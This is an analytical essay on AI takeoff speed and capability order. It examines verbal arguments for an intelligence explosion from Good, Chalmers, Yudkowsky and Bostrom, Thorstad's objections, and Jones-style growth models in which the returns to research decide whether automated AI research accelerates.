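# What a priori arguments can establish about AI takeoff speed and the order of AI capabilities

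## Takeoff speed, capability order and what makes an argument a priori

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world, and takeoff speed is how fast that happens. People began arguing about it long before there were any systems to observe. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In much of the later debate, people have likewise started from general principles, such as that self-improvement compounds or that digital work is easier to automate than physical work, and concluded that AI will pass human level at a certain speed or acquire its abilities in a certain order. These arguments are a priori in the loose sense that their premises are general principles or definitions rather than measurements of the AI systems they are about.

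Companies and governments now face decisions that depend on whether AI research will produce systems that speed up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, urged governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their own research and to develop ways of constraining it. By the end of November, Anthropic wanted Congress to make every leading laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary by Tech Trenches, which doubts the company's motives.

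### Speed from where to where

"Takeoff speed" has no meaning until someone specifies a starting level, a finishing level and a quantity to measure between them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to an intellect vastly greater than all of present humanity's combined. On his scale, which Kokotajlo summarises for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But if AI passes people at one skill after another, there may be no particular day on which it becomes "roughly human-level", and so no clear point from which to measure.

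In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of takeoff speed that needs only economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Kokotajlo applied the test to the past by checking whether output had ever doubled over some interval without first doubling over one four times as long. This appears to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, though the records are thin, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

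"Slow" is a misleading word for what Christiano's test picks out. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is simply human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. World output then first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one to three times human output. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so world output nearly doubled over those four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though AI output went from about 1 per cent of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling comes as it rises from half of human output to twice human output. World output grew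 by only about 50 per cent in the four years before that, so the takeoff is fast.

Output also lags behind AI capability. A company could own a system better than any human scientist while farms and hospitals ran much as before. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because physical experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

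AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance raises the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold based on a version of this measure. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work, provided that the automation of research, and not extra computing power, plausibly explains the increase. METR tried to estimate AI-attributable acceleration from inside the company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

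That factor is different from labour uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of individual researchers or engineers. Labour uplift is usually much larger, for reasons Cotra explains. AI capabilities grow partly because developers use more computing power in training and partly because they find better algorithms. Suppose each has supplied half of past growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. (Cotra's own range is two to three times.) Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simplest model, which weights the two equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then moves up to about ten because faster progress uses up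 the easy ideas sooner. Engineers could therefore be right that they work ten times faster even if their company's models improve only twice as fast as before.

Takeoff speed is separate from arrival date. A forecaster could expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI in 2028 and then twenty years of gradual improvement. Speed is also separate from continuity, which is whether progress jumps or follows a curve predictable from earlier points. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, another LessWrong post, argues that people say "slow" when they mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date because early AI is already helping to build later AI. The gradual curve in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* has this shape because early coding tools speed up research a little and later systems do the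 vast majority of it. The first stages therefore take slightly less time than one would naively expect, and the last stages take much less.

### Order and feedback

A capability sequence is a claimed order in which AI systems gain particular abilities. Chan and colleagues, for example, write that AI may well automate AI research before most other work, because the work is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a large competitive advantage, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they themselves work. The order matters for takeoff speed because, if AI research is automated early, AI can start to accelerate its own development while people still do most other jobs. Progress inside a laboratory could then accelerate greatly well before world output changes. The order can also matter for safety, for instance if models able to help with biological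 attacks arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Some writers reserve the term for the extreme case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without any human intervention. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore mean that a laboratory's models contribute usefully to their successors, or that they develop those successors without human involvement.

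An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues describe it as compressing years of advances into months or less. A feedback loop does not guarantee an explosion. As they point out, better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms alone drive the process while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. This version gets the most attention because a company can set an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

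### From deduction to extrapolation

Philosophers call a claim a priori if we can know it without relying on experience. Hardly any argument about AI meets that standard entirely, so it is more useful to ask how much of an argument rests on measurement.

At one extreme, an argument relies on no empirical evidence. For example, if a machine outdoes people at every intellectual task, and designing machines is an intellectual task, then it follows by deduction alone that the machine outdoes people at designing machines. This doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build.

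Answering those questions requires a quantitative model. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality grows faster when more labour goes into research and more slowly as new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, the pace of progress depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If someone picks *r* by intuition, the model has a guessed parameter, and its answer is only as good as that guess, even though the mathematics is strictly deductive. The parameter counts as measured if someone estimates it from the historical record. Ho and Whitfill, on whose figures Chan and colleagues rely, obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Even with a measured *r*, the equation comes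 from general theory that economists have checked only against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates of an explosion.

Extrapolation continues a measured curve without relying on a mechanism. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent rate holds, AI will handle tasks of several months by mid-2028. The measurements don't establish that the rate will hold, so this is an assumption. The choice of curve is also an assumption, but it can be partly tested. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and compares how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Such a comparison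 can favour one curve over another within the record, but it can't show that the curve that predicts best will continue past the last data point.

An argument that starts from data can still depend on a priori steps. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams built a general law of acceleration on the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the law to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Although the coal figures were measurements, the prediction depended entirely on the a priori step from coal to thought. Bostrom was more careful in 2009. He thought it likely that present trends would continue and that superintelligence would prove feasible but, according to Fisher and Severini, held that nobody could guarantee either a priori.

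Companies also mix the kinds of support. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The policy permits this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration, but relying on expectations makes the determination partly a forecast.

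### Four questions for any argument

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Most of the rigour in debates about takeoff goes into validity. For example, Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at its estimated level after full automation, and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This result has the form "if P, then a fast takeoff". Concluding that takeoff will be fast also requires P, which is a claim about the world that algebra cannot establish. The condition is easily lost when such results are reported to a wider audience. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first writes that, according to the paper, self-improving models "will" create an explosion, and mentions only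 further down that Chan and colleagues consider one far from certain.

Modest doubts about several premises add up to a large doubt that all of them are true. Chan and colleagues list four obstacles: diminishing returns, limits on computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that take time no matter who runs them. If, for illustration, each obstacle independently has a 20 per cent chance of preventing an explosion, the chance that none does is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent. The conclusion can still be true if a premise is false. For example, software returns could be too weak for an explosion, and takeoff could still be fast because AI had also improved the hardware.

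It helps to ask the same four questions about every argument. Does the conclusion follow from the premises? How does anyone know the premises are true? What would the argument rule out? What observation would change its conclusion?

The claim that AI will automate AI research before most other work does not strictly follow from the research being digital and easy to score. Plenty of ordinary software development is digital and easy to score too, and research may include a part that is hard to automate, such as deciding which experiments should get the computing power. An outsider could check how digital the work is, but the premise that digital and measurable work is automated first is a generalisation. If the claim is only that AI research "may well" be automated first, it is compatible with any order of events. Without that hedge, it rules out a world in which AI has taken over most office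 work while AI companies still need human researchers, and signs of such a world would count against it.

An intelligence explosion is harder to define. Chan and colleagues concede this in a note and leave a precise definition to future work. Without one, two people could look at the same year of progress and disagree about whether an explosion had started. The paper is more specific about what could prevent a software intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that one cannot happen if useful experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. AI companies could measure whether experiments scale this way.

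## Verbal arguments for an intelligence explosion

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that other writers often date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few lines long:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
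2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The third line follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. An explosion requires a series of machines, each a better designer than the last, and the definition implies only that the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person. The definition also compares the machine with individuals, whereas large organisations build AI systems. A machine could be a better designer than any single engineer and still design worse machines than a company that employs thousands of them.

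Suppose, though, that every machine does design a better one. This still fixes neither a limit nor a date:

| Intelligence of successive machines | Time between machines | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on | Any | Never passes 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | One year each | About a thousandfold rise in ten years |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | One year, then six months, then three | Every doubling fits within two years |

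Each machine designs a better one in every row, but progress accelerates only in the last row. The absence of a ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. If the successive gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, intelligence eventually passes any given level, but it takes more than 12,000 machines to get from 1 to 10.

### How much each machine adds

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to supply the missing steps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Every line of his argument carries the proviso that no "defeater" gets in the way:

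1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So superintelligence will arrive before too long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers defends the second line, the extension premise, by arguing that people will probably arrive at AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not extendible in this sense, because emulating a human brain more accurately gives a more faithful copy, not a more intelligent one. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. But if "extendible" already means "easily improved", the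 claim that the method will be extendible assumes most of the conclusion. Part of Chalmers's case is that computing products have always become obsolete soon after they appeared, which is a generalisation from experience, not a deduction.

For the third line, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This rules out the first row of the table. If the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers and every later machine improves on its own designer by the same percentage, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designers. Chalmers himself notes that without the thesis, the gains might shrink from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above that of the original designers.

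To support proportionality, he suggests that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that returns stay high over many generations. The example is also about design ability rather than intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the gap in design ability between him and an average person may have been enormous. These objections leave the proportionality thesis with little support, though they don't refute it.

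Whether gains in intelligence are "proportionate" also depends on the scale used to measure them. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. For example, machines that score 2, 4, 8 and 16 improve by 100 per cent at each step, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale they score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the percentage gains shrink. He answers that the scale has to match our intuitive sense of intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one superhuman system is twice as intelligent as another.

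Chalmers avoids this problem by dropping the word "intelligence". The argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and some other capacity we care about that rises along with it. This makes the premises easier to test, since one can check whether systems that program better also build better programmers. It also exposes another gap, because an AI system might become an extraordinary programmer without becoming much better at biology or persuasion. Chalmers treats the strength of such correlations as an open question.

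### How long each round takes

Even assuming proportionality, the argument doesn't establish how long each step takes. The forty-nine machines above would take about four years at a month each and almost a century at two years each. When Chalmers gives the full reasoning for the third line, he leaves "soon after" out of the conclusion. He says that restoring it requires the extra premise that systems beyond human level will run on much faster hardware than brains. He also stipulates that "soon after" means "within decades", though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable. On Bostrom's scale, a takeoff that lasts decades is slow, so someone could accept every line of the argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

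The extra premise about hardware can make the explosion extremely fast. Suppose that each machine takes two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and that this continues forever. In calendar time, the first machine takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Chalmers calculates that infinitely many generations would fit into four years. He doesn't expect this to happen literally, because the laws of physics set limits.

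The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers a similar series. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, researchers running on those computers might take 18 months for the first doubling, then 9, then 4.5, and computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't trust that figure either, but he thinks researchers who run on faster and faster computers should make faster progress. That is reasonable for work that consists of thinking. But a chip factory takes just as long to build however quickly its designers think, so the intervals stop halving once the work that can't be sped up takes up most of the time.

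Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated in 2008 whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. In 2013 Yudkowsky recast the matter as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, that is, how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by putting its existing ability into better hardware or algorithms. His argument for an explosion comes to this:

1. An AI can reinvest its cognitive work in larger or faster hardware and in better algorithms.
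2. Each round of reinvestment yields enough new ability to fund a bigger round.
3. The early rounds are short, because the AI can rewrite its software or get hold of more existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.
4. So the AI's abilities can grow very quickly by human standards.

Yudkowsky explains the second and third lines with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron one step earlier. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In the Chicago pile *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and the pile needed them to get *k* above 1. He notes that if *k* had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled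 every tenth of a second. The same return per step can therefore produce growth rates that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, depending on how long a step takes.

Applied loosely to AI, *k* distinguishes three cases. If it is below 1, each round of self-improvement yields less than the last and the process dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, much as earlier technologies did. If it is far above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an intelligence explosion. The argument for the third case rests partly on human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. It is also evidence about how natural selection improved brains, and may be weak evidence about how easily an AI could find better algorithms.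 He finds no single law in a wider survey of growth curves, from chess programs to scientific papers, so he advises against treating any one curve as typical of self-improvement.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seems at first to supply what the earlier arguments lack, because it contains an equation for speed:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

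Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The argument built on the equation goes as follows:

1. Intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will stay level or fall around the time AI reaches human level.
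3. Optimization power will rise, because a promising project attracts more effort and because the AI increasingly contributes to its own design.
4. So improvement will speed up, and a fast or moderate takeoff is likely.

*Superintelligence 6*, a post about a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, explains that he expects a feedback loop to start after a "crossover" point, when much of the optimization power comes from the AI itself. He doesn't rule out a slow takeoff.

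The first premise is close to a definition. If a company doubled its design effort and its models improved no faster than before, one could conclude that recalcitrance had doubled, and the equation would still hold. Any history of AI could be made to fit in the same way. The equation has empirical content only if someone measures effort, intelligence and recalcitrance separately, or commits in advance to how recalcitrance will change. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise.

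How fast intelligence grows depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes as intelligence increases. In Bostrom's worked example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The equation gives these figures if people alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, the system starts by contributing as much effort as they do and contributes more as it becomes more intelligent, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. With the same starting pace and assumptions about effort but constant recalcitrance, the thousandfold increase takes about 13.5 years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it takes more than 2,000 years.

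Thorstad finds five reasons in Bostrom's chapter to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly improve the first working emulation of a brain. An AI might absorb a huge store of human writing, such as the Library of Congress. People might run it on more or faster hardware. A single clever insight might complete the software. Or a system might become good enough at general reasoning to improve its own design. Thorstad finds the first three plausible as descriptions of progress but sees no reason to think they would sustain an explosion, and he regards the last two as restatements of the hope that one will happen.

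This is mostly fair, though more hardware deserves some weight because it lets people run more copies of an AI researcher as well as faster ones. The library is a particularly weak example, since an AI can get the benefit of first reading it only once. Developers have already trained today's language models on very large collections of text, before anything like a takeoff, and much of that gain is therefore no longer available to speed one up.

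Bostrom gets the inverse proportion by supposing that a system has been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, a pace he compares with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with advances in software. If constant effort keeps producing doublings, each extra unit of capacity must take less effort than the one before. But effort on chips was far from constant. Thorstad cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so that keeping the same pace took eighteen times as much research.

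This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it appears to. At one doubling every two years, computing power doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, a rise of more than two millionfold. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, and their number had grown in line with computing power, the supply of research would have risen by the same factor, while the amount needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold. Doublings would have come faster and faster, at least until the time needed to build factories limited the pace.

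Thorstad's other objection to the passage is harder to answer. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Transistor counts therefore can't establish Bostrom's premise, which is about how hard it is to raise intelligence.

### The case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues more broadly against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He points out that this is a strong claim. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years, so defenders usually assume faster than exponential growth. The hypothesis also requires rapid growth to last. A 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating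 growth of world population to an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary support, and advocates have offered only a few suggestive considerations. How far this objection applies depends on the claim. A thousandfold rise in intelligence within 18 months is extraordinary, but a tenfold rise in the pace of AI research that lasts a few years is less clearly so. He sets weaker economic claims aside as contentious but worth serious consideration.

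Good ideas also become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing, and concludes that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem. He is right, but AI could greatly increase the amount of research. As he acknowledges in a note, diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI can supply. Progress accelerates if the supply grows quickly enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, and the returns to research, *r*, measure whether it does.

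His third reason is that a process can go no faster than its slowest necessary part allows. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. The limit would be a factor of two if AI could speed up only half the work, and a factor of a hundred if it could speed up 99 per cent. This refutes any argument for unlimited acceleration that ignores the part AI can't speed up. The acceleration can still be large, since at ten times the usual pace, a century of progress takes a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, is about a speed-up of roughly this kind, with a century of technological progress in a few years. People can try to measure how much of the work AI can't speed up.

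His fourth reason is physical limits. Chipmakers already face circuits that overheat, plants that cost billions of dollars and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Everyone in this debate accepts that growth must stop somewhere, but they disagree about how far it can go first. Physics gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that it can go a long way. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and pass signals along at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He estimates that thinking could in principle run at least a million times faster. At a million times the speed, as much thinking as a person could do in the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would take about 21 hours. This argument concerns what physics permits and gives no reason to think that anyone could build such a system soon. Progress could still slow for years at some obstacle far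 below the final limit.

Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear growth in performance. He draws on Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If an AI's intelligence grows this slowly compared with its hardware, each doubling of the hardware would add only a constant amount of intelligence.

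The evidence is good, but the conclusion again depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points added to a player's rating multiplies the player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten. Someone who measured chess ability by those odds would therefore see exponential growth where the ratings show a straight line. Better software can also raise ratings without better hardware. In Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, whereas the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, roughly a fifth of the computing power.

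Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. They can now point to the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, which has doubled repeatedly, a trend that Chan and colleagues extrapolate. This answers his challenge, but it doesn't show that AI has been driving its own improvement, because over the same years companies used far more computing power and people still did most of the research.

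### What is left to measure

The verbal arguments do establish that an intelligence explosion is a coherent possibility. There is no contradiction in a series of machines that arrive at shorter and shorter intervals until they are far beyond human ability, and known physics appears to leave room for one. Anyone who thinks it won't happen needs a reason drawn from how AI research works. So does anyone who thinks it will, and the arguments are useful here because they identify what the two would have to find out:

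- how much an improvement in an AI system adds to its ability to design the next one
- how long each round takes, including experiments and training
- how quickly further improvements become harder to find
- what share of the work AI cannot speed up
- how far progress can go before it reaches a limit
- which other abilities improve along with the ability to do AI research

Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and state which historical observations would refute it. Anyone who expects returns to collapse would have to explain how human engineers kept computing power growing exponentially for decades even though their brains did not improve. The same growth came to need eighteen times as much research, which anyone who expects progress to get no harder would have to explain.

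## Growth models: when self-improvement accelerates

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation in which growing research effort competes with ideas that get harder to find. He meant it to explain economic growth, but several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to extra effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 40% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

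Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The growth rate rises with research effort and falls as past improvements accumulate. If λ and β are both 1 and a company keeps its research staff the same size, the growth rate halves each time its software doubles in quality. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 9 and the third takes 18. To keep doubling its software quality every 4.5 months, the company would have to double its staff just as often. According to the philosopher Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones suggested that something similar had happened in the economy at large, with better technology allowing the population to grow exponentially and the growing population keeping technology improving exponentially.

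In this notation, the returns to research, *r*, are λ divided by β. Between 1971 and 2014, the computing power of chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, so *r* was about 5. That figure doesn't carry over to AI software, because research effort here includes spending on equipment as well as on people. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* is lower when only labour increases, as it would in a software intelligence explosion.

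Jones's equation with a fixed β specifies in advance how difficulty will increase, whereas Bostrom's equation can be made to fit any history of progress. Bostrom's worked example, in which constant effort keeps producing doublings, amounts to setting β to zero.

### AI as the research staff

So far *E* has been a number of people, which a company can increase only by hiring. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software then means more research effort, and the simplest assumption is that the two rise in proportion, so that E = kA for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives:

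growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as the software improves. If λ is larger than β, so that *r* = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If they are equal (*r* = 1), the growth rate is constant and progress is exponential. If λ is smaller (*r* < 1), the growth rate falls and each doubling takes longer than the last. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for acceleration and deceleration, "foom" and "fizzle".

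The substitution is older than the recent papers. According to Ord, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used it in 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec used it in 1999 and 2003, in models where AI researchers speed up the improvement of computer hardware.

The size of the AI workforce has no effect on the threshold. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word). In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, provided that an expert-level system needs no more computing power to run than today's systems do. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. But *k* appears in the equation only as a constant multiplier, so a workforce of millions would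 make everything happen sooner, but progress would still fade if *r* were below 1.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that effort rises in proportion to software quality depends on what *A* measures. If a company finds a way to run the same AI system on half the computing power, it can run twice as many copies on its existing chips, so effort doubles almost by definition. Software also improves when developers learn to train a more capable system with the same computing power, but it is much less clear how many extra researchers such an improvement is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion here too, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. The assumption is much like Chalmers's proportionality thesis in algebraic form, with research effort in place of the capacity to design intelligent systems.

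A modest departure from proportionality moves the threshold. If doubling *A* multiplied the effective workforce by only 1.6, *r* would have to exceed about 1.5 for progress to accelerate. If it multiplied the workforce by 2.5, an *r* of 0.8 would be enough. The second case is plausible because even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one, in which case gains in capability would be worth more than the simple model assumes. The existing estimates of *r* for AI research concern the efficiency of training, for which proportionality is a guess. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the efficiency of running a system.

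Ord points out that when *A* stands for efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. The number of AI researchers grows ever faster, but each stays as clever as before. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was a better use of their time. This is reasonable for the speed of research, but a conclusion about superintelligence needs the further premise that a vast number of human-level researchers would find out how to build it.

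### A small change in an exponent

To see how much the exponents matter, suppose the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this figure because, according to recent estimates, better software alone has been doubling training efficiency about that often. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
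| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times the last | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 0 | Same as the last | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 16 months | 91 months |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take a little over two years in the first row and more than seven and a half years in the last. If β is 1, the rows correspond to *r* values of 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Even an estimate of *r* accurate to within 20 per cent, which would be remarkably precise for such a quantity, might not be enough to tell whether AI progress would accelerate or slow down. Chan and colleagues use far less precise estimates, and in two of the three fields they cover, the plausible range includes values both above and below 1.

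Watching the process begin would not help much either. The first three doublings take about 12 months in the first row, 13.5 in the second and 16 in the third. Measurements of AI progress are too rough to distinguish these reliably. Ord argues more generally that the behaviour of such feedback loops is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, so if the measured values fall anywhere near it, the future will be very hard to predict from them.

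The ratio *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary even when *r* stays the same. To calculate how long the pace of progress takes to rise tenfold, Chan and colleagues use average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and the pace has risen tenfold after 8.5 doublings, or about 17 months.

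A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's theory λ is at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the reasons to expect diminishing returns. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, β must be about 0.72, and the tenfold rise takes 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes 44 months. Progress accelerates in all of these cases, and even the slowest would be dramatic, but the estimate of "about a year and a half" depends on a value of λ that Jones's theory gives reason to doubt.

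An *r* below 1 does not guarantee a slow takeoff either. Suppose that, at the moment of full automation, the huge AI workforce immediately makes software progress ten times faster, and that λ − β is −0.2. The first doubling takes two weeks instead of 4.5 months, and ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about nine months. That is roughly a third of the time the accelerating process in the table takes, even though progress here slows down from the first day. Progress would return to its old pace only after the software had improved 100,000-fold.

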